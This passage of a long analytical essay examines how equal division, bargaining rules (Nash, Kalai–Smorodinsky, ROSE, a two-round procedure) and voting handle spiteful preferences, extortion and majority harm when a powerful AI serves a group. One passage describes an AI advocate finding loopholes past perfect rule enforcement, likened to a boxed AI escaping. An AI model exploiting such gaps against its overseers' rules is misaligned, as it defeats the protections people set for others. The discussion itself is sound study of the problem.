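It is hard to say how large *r* would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives two reasons why it might be high. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good things that could make up for them. Someone who rejects both reasons would put *r* at about 1, in which case the others would lose little if 1% of people were punishers.

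### When the two fallback points differ

The lottery and the equal split are equally bad only if harm grows in proportion to the resources used. The table shows the others' fallback under different assumptions, still with 1% punishers and a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

| Assumption about harm | Random dictator | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| It is proportional to the resources used | −0.01 | −0.01 |
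| 1% of all resources is enough to do the most harm possible | −0.01 | −99.01 |
| 1% of all resources is too little to do any harm | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| People don't mind what happens outside their own shares | −0.01 | 0.99 |

In the second row, surprisingly, people who dislike harm would prefer the lottery. If a small amount of resources is enough to do as much harm as people can care about, an equal split guarantees that harm, while the lottery makes it unlikely.

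Limits on how bad things can get help in other cases. If nothing could be more than 10 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would give the others 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. The equal split would also give them at least 0.89 if harm grew at most in proportion to the resources used. But if 1% of the resources were enough to cause the full harm, the equal split would still give them −9.01.

Some people think that, past a certain point, more good things don't make the world any better. These people are easy to satisfy through trade. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if they count bad things separately, even a perfect life in their own shares can't make up for harm elsewhere. If the worst possible harm outweighs the best possible good, they would consider a rich world that reaches both limits worse than nothing.

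The last row applies to people who care only about their own shares, provided that nobody can reach them there. They have nothing to fear from punishers who mistreat other beings on the punishers' own land. A random dictator offers them no such protection, because a punisher who wins the draw also controls their shares. This is an important advantage of the equal split, but it doesn't protect people who mind suffering wherever it occurs.

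Paying punishers to stop is also harder under an equal split than in a parliament. Suppose 100 of 10,000 owners are punishers. With an *r* of 100, each punisher does harm worth 100 shares, spread over 9,900 people. Each victim loses about a hundredth of a share to each punisher and won't pay more than that to stop him. Together the victims would gain from paying him two shares, but each is tempted to let the others pay. So the harm may happen even though everyone, including the punisher, would have preferred a deal. A parliament can avoid this problem because its decision binds everyone.

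### Sincere spite and extortion

Cederborg's punishers sincerely want to punish people and would do so even if they had nothing to gain from bargaining, and he assumes that each delegate represents what its client really wants. Lie detectors would therefore not solve the problem. But people can also pretend to be spiteful, or threaten to do something they would rather not do.

The trees in the valley, which are worth 5 to Ann, illustrate the difference. In the original story, Ben gains 3 by felling them. Suppose instead that he has no use for the timber and would lose 1 by felling them, but threatens to do it unless Ann pays him 4. The table gives Ann's and Ben's gains, counting the trees' value as part of hers.

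| | Ann pays | Ann refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ben really wants the timber | Ann 1, Ben 4 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| Ben is bluffing | Ann 1, Ben 4 | Ann 5, Ben 0 |
| Ben has bound himself to fell the trees if she refuses | Ann 1, Ben 4 | Ann 0, Ben −1 |

Ann makes the same payment in each row, but only the first row shows an ordinary trade. In that row, Ben would have felled the trees without a deal, so paying him makes Ann better off than the equal split with no trade. In the other two rows, Ben would have left the trees alone if he couldn't bargain with her. Paying him makes her worse off than the equal split with no trade, so the equal-split guarantee fails even though she agreed to pay.

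Ben can bind himself, for example by signing a contract with a logging company that takes effect if Ann doesn't pay. If she pays, he gains 4 and the trees stay up, but if she refuses, both lose.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this kind of extortion on a larger scale. In their example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. They contrast this with ordinary trade, where both sides can agree that the deal did no damage.

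Extortion can do harm even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with better values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. If people do carry out some threats, they could use a small fraction of the world's resources to do enough harm to cancel much of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

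Never giving in to threats works against a bluffer, who gains nothing and may stop trying. It also discourages people from committing themselves to carry out threats, if they expect to be refused. But it doesn't stop a sincere punisher, who is willing to do harm for nothing in return.

If Ann can't tell who is sincere, she may miss worthwhile deals. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben would really fell the trees. The trees are worth 5 to her, so she will pay at most 2.5 to be sure of saving them. A sincere Ben wants at least 3, so he turns her down and fells the trees. They can make a deal only if she thinks that chance is at least 60%.

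Making concessions to sincere punishers so that they don't punish also gives other people a reason to imitate them, or even to become spiteful if they can change their own preferences. A group that makes these concessions may therefore end up with more punishers.

### The garbage game

Harmful uses of shares can make agreement unstable even when nobody is spiteful. Shapley and Shubik (1969) gave an example about garbage in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*. Abe (2020) describes and extends it in *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*.

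Suppose everyone has a yard and a bag of garbage, and can put the bag in anyone's yard. When some people form a group, they dump their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump theirs on the group. If everyone joins, there are no outsiders, and the group has to keep all the garbage.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal first agree to keep one bag each. Ann and Ben could do better by dumping both their bags on Cal and sharing the one he dumps on them. But that arrangement won't last either, as the table shows.

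| Who acts together | Ann's bags | Ben's bags | Cal's bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann and Ben, who share Cal's bag | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| Ann and Cal, who takes Ben's bag | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben and Cal, with Ben taking Ann's bag | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben, with Ann taking Cal's bag | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In each row after the first, two people have found a deal that leaves both of them with less garbage than in the row above. This can go on forever, because however the three divide their garbage, the two with the most have at least two bags between them and could reduce that to one by acting together. Economists use the term "core" for the set of agreements that no group can profitably leave, and in this game the core is empty. It is also empty with more than three people, because all but one of them can dump their bags on the last person and get only one in return. With two people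 the core is not empty, since neither can do better than one bag by acting alone.

In the competitive equilibrium for ordinary goods, no group could make all its members better off by leaving with their equal shares. That result relies on people being unable to harm those outside their group. If everyone has to keep garbage in their own yard, Ann and Ben still have two bags between them after leaving Cal, so the agreement to keep one bag each is stable.

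Shapley and Shubik let people compensate each other within a group. Abe studies the case where they can't, and each person only chooses where to put their own garbage. If everyone stands in a circle and dumps on the next person, no group can make all its members better off by changing where they dump while the others carry on as before. When the bags are equal, everyone ends up with one, as if they had all kept their own.

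Abe also considers cautious groups, which abandon an arrangement only if they are sure to gain no matter how the others respond. Many more arrangements are then stable, including bullying, in which everyone else dumps their bags on the person with the smallest bag, who has the least to throw back.

When three people have equally heavy bags of garbage, fear of retaliation can also persuade cautious people to keep their own. It can't if the bags weigh 3, 12 and 15 kilograms, because the owners of the two heavy bags can dump them on the third person, who has only 3 kilograms to dump in return.

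## Ways of limiting punitive preferences

Fear of retaliation protects only people who have the means to retaliate. The owner of the 3-kilogram bag needs a rule that protects him whatever his neighbours want. A group might ignore punitive wishes, forbid owners to act on them, or change the way owners bargain.

### Ignoring some preferences

The economist John Harsanyi held that a society should seek the highest average utility for its members. But in 1977 he proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, from the calculation. He argued that we help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else.

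In the same year, Ronald Dworkin, who devised the clamshell auction, went further. He argued, according to BLTC Research's *Preference*, that treating people with equal respect means counting only their personal preferences, about what they themselves do or get, and ignoring all external ones. Otherwise, some people's wishes would count twice. Suppose Ann and Cal both want a vacant house. Ben doesn't need it, but he looks down on Cal and would rather see Ann get it. If the group counts every preference, Cal loses the house by two to one because of what Ben thinks of him.

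In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also leaves every external preference out of the measure that society should maximize. He didn't think people were selfish. He argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, rather than to enjoy having helped them. But society already counts that happiness once, as the children's own.

A letter in The New York Review of Books objected to Dworkin that arguments for welfare programmes, or any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. A utilitarian can reply that a hungry person's wish for food is a personal preference, so feeding the hungry raises total utility even if other people's concern for them isn't counted.

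This reply doesn't help a method that relies on consent. In Christiano's kingdom, the nobles support the tax only because they care about the peasants. If that concern doesn't count, the tax makes every noble worse off, and a group looking for a Pareto improvement has to reject it. The deal between Victoria and Paul would also look like a loss for both, since she gives up money and he gives up meat.

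A group could keep benevolent preferences and ignore only antisocial ones, as Harsanyi first proposed, but then someone has to decide which preferences are antisocial. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes them as a willingness to make others worse off even if one also ends up worse off, and distinguishes them from altruistic punishment, in which people punish someone for violating a social norm. A fanatic who wants heretics to suffer would say he is an altruistic punisher, because heresy violates the most important norm. To answer him, the group has to decide whose norms are right, and equal division was supposed to leave that kind of question open.

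Harsanyi mentions another possible limit, which the philosophers Derek Parfit, James Griffin and Thomas Scanlon suggested: count only desires about things that significantly affect a person's own life, including the well-being of family and close friends. That would exclude most wishes about distant heretics, but also a conservationist's wish to save a faraway forest. Punitive wishes arising from a long feud with a neighbour might still count, because the feud affects the lives of the people in it.

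Some punitive wishes might disappear if the group first corrected people's mistakes. Harsanyi would count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work against it, but would ask for a different one if he were better informed. Similarly, Ben may want Ann to suffer because he wrongly believes she poisoned his well. But Harsanyi expects informed preferences to differ too, because people have had different experiences and grown up under different influences. Someone whose parents taught him to hate heretics might still hate them after learning all the facts.

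People can also disguise spite as a wish about their own affairs. For example, Ben might ask for a high fence on his own land only because it would block Ann's view. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem.

Even a perfect filter for punitive preferences has little effect when owners set their own terms. In the earlier bargain over X and Y, Ben's spite lowered the value of Ann's share from 5.83 to 5.36. An arbitrator who ignored his spite could restore it to 5.83. But if trade is voluntary, Ben can refuse the arbitrator's terms. He can also still harm Ann outside the trade, for example by burning damp leaves upwind of her house.

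### Asking the person concerned

Cederborg would give people a say in which preferences about them count. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* considers an AI that acts for a large group, including an ordinary person called Steve. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being, or if he would approve of counting it. Everyone else in the group would have the same protection.

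In Yudkowsky's example, the 1% of people who were punishers reduced what everyone else could expect from a random draw to −0.01. Under Cederborg's rule, the punishers' delegates can't ask for hell. If these delegates ask for something the others don't mind, the others can expect 0.99 and so no longer have any reason to agree to a milder punishment.

Cederborg thinks the problem goes beyond the lottery, because under any voting rule billions of other people decide which wishes about Steve the AI adopts, and Steve has almost no say. Cederborg concludes that Steve should oppose any AI that simply does what a group wants, even one that works as its designers intended.

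We can try the rule on Sen's example of Prude and Lewd. If each refuses to let the other's wishes about him count, only their wishes about their own reading are left, so Lewd reads the book. If each agrees to let the other's wishes count, Prude reads it, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. The consent clause therefore allows trade.

But Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd because he thinks it would corrupt Lewd. He can call this concern for Lewd's well-being, and his preference then counts without Lewd's approval. A fanatic might also claim that pain will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg replies that the rule prevents the disaster in his example on essentially any common-sense reading of its terms. He seems right about extreme cases, since hardly anyone would call endless torture good for the victim. But Prude's kind of concern is much more ordinary, and the rule does little to protect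 Lewd from it.

It can also be unclear whom a preference is about. If Steve dumps garbage in Cal's yard, Cal can say he is concerned only about his yard. But if Steve robs Ann and she wants him in prison, her wish is clearly about Steve. It isn't for his good, and he is unlikely to approve, so the rule ignores it along with the fanatic's wish. The group could make an exception for crimes, but fanatics would then want the exception to cover heresy too.

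The rule covers only members of the group. Suppose a punisher wants to create new beings and make them suffer, and doesn't care who finds out. The rule wouldn't apply to his wish because it isn't about any member, even if many members would be horrified.

### Restricting what owners may do

A group can also restrict what people do with their shares without restricting what they want. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person a separate utopia and an AI advocate to represent them, and people could pool their resources. Everywhere, basic rules would forbid torturing anyone against their will, even if the torturer enjoyed it, and using a utopia as a weapon. Any mind that someone created would have to consent enthusiastically to being created.

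If these rules worked, a punisher could do far less harm with his share, so the others would have much less reason to buy him off. Roko also expects distance to prevent most conflicts, since few people today pursue a vendetta against someone on another continent.

In a discussion of the proposal, Cederborg described how an advocate could hurt someone without breaking any of the rules. In his example, Bob believes in a duty to punish heretics. Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate looks for a way to make Steve suffer.

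The advocate creates OldSteve, a version of Steve as he would become under certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically to his creation. Nobody tortures him, but he then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Steve doesn't share OldSteve's beliefs, but he regards OldSteve as a version of himself and finds his suffering horrifying. The advocate can make many more copies with slight variations and keep them alive for a long time.

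Roko replied that this is a problem only if the advocates are much more capable than the AIs that check for aggression. Roko saw no reason to expect that, and pointed out that in today's societies the state is usually much stronger than the individual. Cederborg answered that his example already assumed perfect enforcement. OldSteve's creation breaks none of the rules, so an enforcer that applies them perfectly would allow it. The group could add a rule against creating people like OldSteve, but a cleverer agent might find another gap that no human had thought of. Cederborg compared this to trying to keep a clever AI in a box when it wants to get out.

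An enforcer as capable as the advocates would help if it could also judge new cases, but the group would then have to tell it what counts as harm or trust its judgment. Roko suggested that AIs could help people negotiate the rules. Cederborg pointed out that such negotiations also need a fallback point, and that people had long overlooked how the random dictator favours punishers.

Roko also suggested a "cosmic block" that would prevent Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. But Bob may remember Steve, and so may others who have met or heard of Steve. Cederborg argued that erasing Steve from all their memories would also erase large parts of their other relationships, including every conversation about him. This would make it harder for an AI to work out what these people would want if they knew more. The advocate would also still want to find heretics and might deduce from other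 traces that Steve exists.

Another of Roko's suggestions would let people give up resources to stop things they object to. If Ann spends resources on a project, Ben can stop it by giving up an equal amount, and both amounts are then destroyed. Roko hoped this would encourage people to negotiate, since both sides lose if they don't.

Cederborg gave the example of ten people who need very little and dislike nine others. If everyone starts with an equal share of 1 unit, the ten can give up 9 of their 10 units to stop everything the nine do, and live on 0.1 units each. The nine are left with nothing. Similarly, a 55% majority could destroy everything the other 45% own and still have 10% of the original resources.

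Roko answered that the system should prohibit threats, and that a majority with such wishes would probably stop anyone from setting it up. Cederborg replied that the people in his examples don't need to threaten anyone, because they are willing to use their spare resources to hurt the others. They also might not care enough to take risks to prevent a system that protects minorities better.

They also disagreed about where to put the safeguards. Cederborg would rather give people a say in which preferences about them an AI adopts than try to restrain an AI that already wants to hurt them. He argues that everyone can have this kind of say without contradiction, whereas people can't all control everything they care about. Roko thought people would fight more over the preferences of a single AI than over separate places to live.

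Roko conceded that people might still fill their utopias with new beings whose role is to admire them. These beings might consent and enjoy their lives while having much less freedom than their creator. If the group forbids this, it prevents lives that the beings would have been glad to live. Roko thought the clearest test was informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of a being's life was miserable, but didn't think any test would draw a sharp line.

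### Bargaining twice

In the 2021 discussion, the participant who proposed using AI advocates also imagined a private utopia for everyone. One rule was that nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. Another participant asked why people would agree to this rule if a large group wanted to simulate someone to punish him, and only he and a few others objected. The first participant answered with a procedure in which people bargain twice.

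In the first round, everyone's preferences are adjusted to remove their interest in what others experience. Let *xᵢ* be everything that person *i* experiences, *x*₋ᵢ everything that everyone else experiences, and *y* anything people may care about that nobody experiences directly. If *u* is person *i*'s utility, the adjusted utility is

*Dᵢu*(*xᵢ*, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = the maximum of *u*(*xᵢ*, *x*′, *y*) over all possible *x*′.

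The procedure replaces other people's experiences with whichever ones person *i* would like best. The proposer called this "denosing", because it removes nosy preferences. People then bargain using these adjusted utilities, with everyone dying as the fallback point.

The procedure then calculates how much the resulting agreement is worth to each person under their real preferences. These values become the fallback point for a second round, in which people bargain using those preferences.

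Suppose Alice gets 1 from living in comfort and loses 2 if Bob does. Bob gets 1 from living in comfort and 0.1 from an unpleasant life, and doesn't care how Alice lives. Death is worth 0 to both. (They are not the people in earlier examples, and here Alice is the punitive one.)

Ordinary Nash bargaining maximizes the product of people's gains over the fallback point. Here, it gives Alice a life in comfort and Bob a lottery. If *p* is Bob's chance of comfort, the lottery is worth 1 − 2*p* to Alice and 0.1 + 0.9*p* to Bob. The product is highest when *p* is about 0.19, which makes the lottery worth about 0.61 to Alice and 0.28 to Bob.

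In the first round of the new procedure, Alice bargains as if Bob were living however she would like best. She therefore bargains only for her own comfort, and they agree that both will live in comfort. This is worth 1 to Bob and, by her real preferences, 1 − 2 = −1 to Alice. In the second round, Alice would like to change the agreement, but Bob already has his best possible outcome and has no reason to accept less, so the agreement stands.

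The difference is larger when many people want to punish the same person, which was one of the proposer's concerns. The table shows what Bob gets if more people have Alice's preferences.

| People who want Bob to live badly | Bob with ordinary Nash bargaining | Bob with two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 1 |

With five enemies, ordinary bargaining no longer gives Bob any chance of comfort. The proposer gave a more familiar example of the same danger, in which most people are disgusted by gay sex and don't want it to happen anywhere. The proposer would rather tolerate distasteful things happening far away than let other people control how a person lives.

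This procedure lets people act on external preferences in the second round, which a permanent ban would not. An altruist can still give things away, and people can make deals about what they dislike in each other's utopias. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own comfort at 1 and don't mind the other's comfort. Each also has a hobby worth 0.1 to its owner and −0.5 to the other. After the first round, each has 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. In the second, they agree to give up their hobbies, and each gets 1.

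However, the procedure leaves the punitive Alice at −1, which she considers worse than everyone dying. It protects Bob by taking away a guarantee that ordinary bargaining gave everyone. If Alice's cooperation is necessary, she has good reason to refuse.

In another case, Bob himself can end up worse off. A participant in the same discussion asked about someone who wants an experience that includes another person's suffering in every detail. Suppose Alice gains 0.5 and Bob loses 3 if her experiences include a suffering copy of Bob. The adjustment leaves Alice's wish in place because the copy is part of her own experience. It also removes Bob's objection, because he bargains as if Alice's experiences were whatever he would like best.

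They therefore agree in the first round that both will live in comfort and that Alice will have her copy. By their real preferences, this is worth 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 to Alice and 1 − 3 = −2 to Bob. In the second round, Bob gives up his comfort to get rid of the copy. If they again maximize the product of their gains, Alice ends up with 1 and Bob with 0.1, which is less than the 0.28 he would have got from ordinary bargaining.

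Treating the copy as if it were Bob doesn't solve the problem either. The copy would then live as Bob wished, and Alice would have to experience the happiness of someone she wanted to see suffer. The proposer hoped that a better mathematical theory could exclude other people's minds from what Alice may ask for. Almost any experience would then satisfy her wish to experience Bob's suffering. But the theory had unsolved problems. The other participant also wondered whether Alice could get around the restriction by describing Bob indirectly, without mentioning his mind.

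Some people may object to things that nobody experiences directly, and the first round leaves those objections in place. For extreme cases, the proposer suggested an adjustment that replaces *y* with its best value too. The group can't make this adjustment for everyone, because then nobody's wishes about *y* would count in the first round. The other participant worried that applying it to people who were too willing to let everyone die might silence altruists who fear enormous suffering. The proposer accepted this for people who would truly rather have no life than any suffering, but doubted there were many.

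### Giving threats no weight

An extortionist doesn't want to carry out his threat, so a group can discourage him by choosing a bargaining rule under which threats gain him nothing. Some rules reward threats instead. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses one called the CoCo value, which makes payoffs depend on a contest where each side tries to maximize its own utility minus the other side's. Hurting the other side is then as useful as helping your own by the same amount.

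The ROSE value, a rule from 2022, gives no weight to a threat that the person making it wouldn't want to carry out. We can use the trees on Ben's land, which are worth 5 to Ann, to compare the two rules. Suppose for now that Ben chooses what happens to the trees and Ann can only pay him.

Under the CoCo value, the fallback point is the action that most increases Ben's utility minus Ann's, and they split the gains from avoiding it equally. Under the ROSE value, Ben gets what he could get by doing what is best for himself, and Ann gets the rest of the greatest possible total. The table shows what Ann pays for different alternatives Ben might have to leaving the trees alone.

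| What Ben could do instead | Ann pays under the CoCo value | Ann pays under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Fell the trees and gain 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fell the trees and lose 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Start a fire that costs Ann 100 and him nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Start the same fire and enjoy it as much as 10 in money | 55 | 10 |

In the third row, the CoCo value rewards Ben for being able to start a fire he doesn't want, while the ROSE value gives him no reason to buy matches.

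The ROSE value also covers cases where both people can act. For each of Ben's moves, we take the greatest total that Ann's reply could produce and subtract the most she could get for herself. Let *S*(Ben) be the highest result among his moves, and define *S*(Ann) in the same way. If *M* is the greatest total they could reach together, Ben gets

½ × (*M* + *S*(Ben) − *S*(Ann)).

In the first row, *M* is 5, *S*(Ben) is 3 − 0 = 3, and *S*(Ann) is 5 − 3 = 2, so Ben gets 3. The fire in the third row gives Ben no advantage because it lowers both the greatest total and what Ann could get for herself by the same amount.

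When Ben acts and Ann can only pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- each person gets at least what they can guarantee on their own;
- they don't pass up an outcome that is better for both;
- options that only duplicate other options change nothing;
- having more options never makes Ben worse off;
- the power to destroy someone's utility at no cost changes nothing.

But the rule doesn't protect Ann from sincere spite. In the last row, Ben really would enjoy the fire, so Ann has to pay him 10. Cederborg's punishers are also sincere. The group could combine the ROSE value with a rule that ignores Ben's enjoyment, but then it would again have to decide which preferences to ignore.

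Applying the rule also requires knowing who owns what. If Ben could steal gold worth 10 from Ann, and theft counted as one of his options, she would have to pay him 10 not to. A group that starts with an equal split can exclude this option by protecting people's shares. It still needs a way to find out what Ben really wants. If felling the trees would leave him 1 worse off but he convinces the group that he would gain 3, the ROSE value has Ann pay him 3.

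People can also make conditional threats, like Ben's contract with the logging company. Such threats can still work under the ROSE value, as its proposer acknowledged, later describing a possible solution for two people but saying that much work remained. It is hard to rule out these threats without also ruling out useful promises, since an offer to reward someone is conditional too. In games where people can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and people would have to bargain over which to choose.

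One reader pointed out that the rule can be unfair to people who provide something useful. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can either sell it to Ann or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to him, so under the ROSE value Ann only has to pay him a cent, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. He can avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes. If there is a 50% chance that Ann will want bread, she could agree to pay $2.02 if she takes the loaf, which gives the baker an average of $1.01.

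### Who benefits from each remedy

The table summarizes whom each remedy protects and whom it leaves worse off.

| Remedy | Whom it protects | Whom it leaves worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all external preferences | People whom others dislike or look down on | Punishers, altruists and people who want to make moral trades |
| Ignore only antisocial preferences | People whom others want to hurt out of malice | Punishers, and anyone whose sense of justice the group mistakes for malice |
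| Count wishes about a person only if they are for that person's good or have that person's approval | Members of the group whom others want to hurt | Punishers, and crime victims who want offenders punished |
| Restrict what owners may do with their shares | People who would suffer harms that the rules prohibit | Punishers, and owners whose harmless projects the rules prohibit |
| Bargain in two rounds | People like Bob, even if they have many enemies | People like Alice, and Bob himself if she wants to experience a suffering copy of him |
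| Use the ROSE value | People who face threats that the other side wouldn't want to carry out | Extortionists, and suppliers who paid their costs before agreeing on a price |

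## Comparison with other rules for combining preferences

The ROSE value and the two-round procedure change how people bargain. A group could also give up equal division and choose an outcome by voting, by adding up utilities or by lot. Even with two people and two goods, the outcome depends heavily on the rule.

### Six rules for Ann and Ben

The simplest alternative is to choose the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later proposed giving everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing anyone else below the fallback point.

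| Rule | Ann holds | Ben holds | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trade | 0.5 X, 0.5 Y | 0.5 X, 0.5 Y | 5 | 5 |
| Random dictator | everything or nothing | everything or nothing | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Market from equal budgets | 0.833 X | 0.167 X, 1 Y | 6.67 | 5 |
| Nash bargaining from the equal split | 0.729 X | 0.271 X, 1 Y | 5.83 | 5.63 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky from zero | 0.714 X | 0.286 X, 1 Y | 5.71 | 5.71 |
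| Largest sum | 1 X | 1 Y | 8 | 4 |

The market outcome is also the Nash bargain when the fallback is getting nothing, because equal budgets lead to the largest product of utilities. If the fallback is the equal split instead, Ben's utility of 5 in the market is no gain, so the product of gains is zero. Nash's rule then gives Ben about a tenth of X on top of what he gets in the market.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ann and Ben each get 57% of what the whole stock is worth to them. If they start from the equal split, this rule gives the same result as Nash's. Each extra unit of X for Ann reduces Ben's value by the same amount, so both rules give the point halfway between Ann's and Ben's limits.

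Maximizing the sum of utilities gives each good to the person with the higher utility for it. The total of 12 is the highest in the table, but Ben would have done better with the equal split, so this rule breaks the equal-split guarantee. In an online discussion of bargaining, Treutlein points out that maximizing the sum can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement, depending on how the group scales people's utilities.

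The fallback point matters even more for the river that the household and the mill owner share. Half the water is worth 9 out of 10 to the household and nothing to the mill owner. If the fallback is nothing for either of them, both bargaining rules give each an even chance of getting the whole river, which is worth 5 to the household on average. If the fallback is the equal split, both rules give the mill owner one chance in 20 of getting the whole river, and the household gets 9.5 on average.

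Under Nash's rule, improving the set of options can make someone worse off, which Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted to avoid. Suppose two people can each get at most 10, and the best compromise gives them 7.5 each. A new option is then added that gives the first person 10 and the second 7. Nash's rule chooses it because 10 × 7 = 70 is more than 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25, so the second person loses half a unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses the new option with 77% probability and the second person's favourite with 23%, which gives each of them about 7.7 on average.

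### What a majority can do to a minority

A majority can outvote someone only in a group of three or more, so suppose Dora, who has Ann's values, joins the original two and they divide X and Y by majority vote.

| Proposal | Ann | Dora | Ben | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Dora each take half of everything | 5 | 5 | 0 | |
| Ann takes X and Ben takes Y | 8 | 0 | 4 | Ann and Ben |
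| Dora takes half of X and Ben takes the rest | 0 | 4 | 7 | Dora and Ben |
| Ann and Dora each take half of everything | 5 | 5 | 0 | Ann and Dora |

The vote cycles, as the garbage game did, and every proposal leaves someone with nothing. In the market, each of the three would have had 4.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Condorcet rules choose that option whenever there is one. There is none here, but there always is one when a majority shares the same first choice. Suppose 51 of 100 people would each pay a cent to see the other 49 lose their homes, and there is nothing they want the group to do more. This option then beats every other by 51 to 49, and a Condorcet rule must choose it. The rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't take into account that the 49 care far more about the outcome than the 51 do.

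Adding up utilities would protect the 49 if the group measured utility in money, since 51 cents is worth much less than 49 homes. But suppose the group scales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. If the only options are taking the homes and leaving them alone, the 51 win again. They lose only if the options also affect things they care about more, such as whether they keep their own homes, because a cent is then a tiny part of each person's scale.

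A random dictator would take the homes with a 51% chance. Nash bargaining from the equal split rules out taking them, because that would leave 49 people worse off than at their fallback point. Under equal division, each of the 51 would have to use their own share to pay for any harm, and a wish worth one cent wouldn't justify the expense unless the harm were extremely cheap.

Majorities are harder to restrain when everyone has to share the result. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study groups that divide time or money among public projects, when each person either likes or dislikes each project. Suppose 100 residents share a hall, and 51 like only films, 40 like only concerts and 9 like only chess.

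| Rule | Films | Concerts | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever most people like | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Help the worst-off first (egalitarian) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each resident assigns 1% of the time | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Largest product of utilities | 51% | 40% | 9% |

The first rule ignores 49 people. The egalitarian rule protects every individual but counts a group with identical tastes as one person, so 51 film lovers get no more time than nine chess players. The third rule divides the hall's time equally among the residents. In the version that Aziz and colleagues study, residents who like several activities give their share to the one with the most support.

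Maximizing the product of utilities gives groups the strongest protection. Under this rule, a tenth of the residents could never all do better by taking a tenth of the hall's time and scheduling it themselves.

### Whether a group has to compare people's utilities

Which outcome has the largest sum depends on the scale of each person's figures, as in Mehta's example. The other rules in the first table give the same outcome on any scale.

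The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats Ann and Ben as equally well served when each gets the same fraction of their best possible gain. The scale of their figures doesn't matter, but a group that uses the rule still has to think this is a fair way to compare them.

Choosing scales carefully doesn't remove the difficulty with sums. Any efficient outcome for Ann and Ben has the largest sum on some scale. If the group multiplies Ben's figures by 4/3, the market outcome ties for the largest sum. X is then worth 8 to each of them, so every division of X gives the same sum as long as Ben keeps Y. The scale that allows the fair outcome also allows very unfair ones, and the group needs another rule to choose between them.

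Two common ways of setting scales are equal range, where everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, and equal variance, where everyone's utilities have the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their own average. Equal variance should stop people from gaining influence by having extreme views about everything, because someone whose utilities are some very high and the rest very low has a large variance, and the rule scales those utilities down.

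It has the opposite effect for someone with an extreme view about one thing. In his 2025 essay on whose wishes a powerful AI should serve, Cederborg describes a person who values exactly one outcome and outvotes billions of people. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose there are *N* equally likely outcomes, and this person gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to all the others. His average is 1/*N*, and his variance is

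(1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*).

To bring the variance of the single-minded person's figures to 1, we divide them by their standard deviation. The gap between his favourite and everything else becomes *N*/√(*N* − 1), which is about √*N*. Someone who likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 between the two halves. The single-minded person therefore outweighs about √*N*/2 such people.

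| Number of outcomes | His gap | People he outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,001 | 100 | 50 |
| 10²¹ | 32 billion | 16 billion |

The last number of outcomes is not unrealistically large. Twenty-two people can form a queue in more than 10²¹ orders, and there are far more ways to arrange the world.

The result also depends on the others' preferences. If they all think his favourite is uniquely terrible and are indifferent between all other outcomes, their gaps are as large as his, and two of them can outvote him. But if one outcome in a hundred, including his favourite, is an equally bad hell to everyone else, each of them has a gap of about 10 between a hell and any other outcome, so he still outweighs about 3 billion people. With equal range, he would count for no more than anyone else.

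### Who gets outsized influence in bargaining

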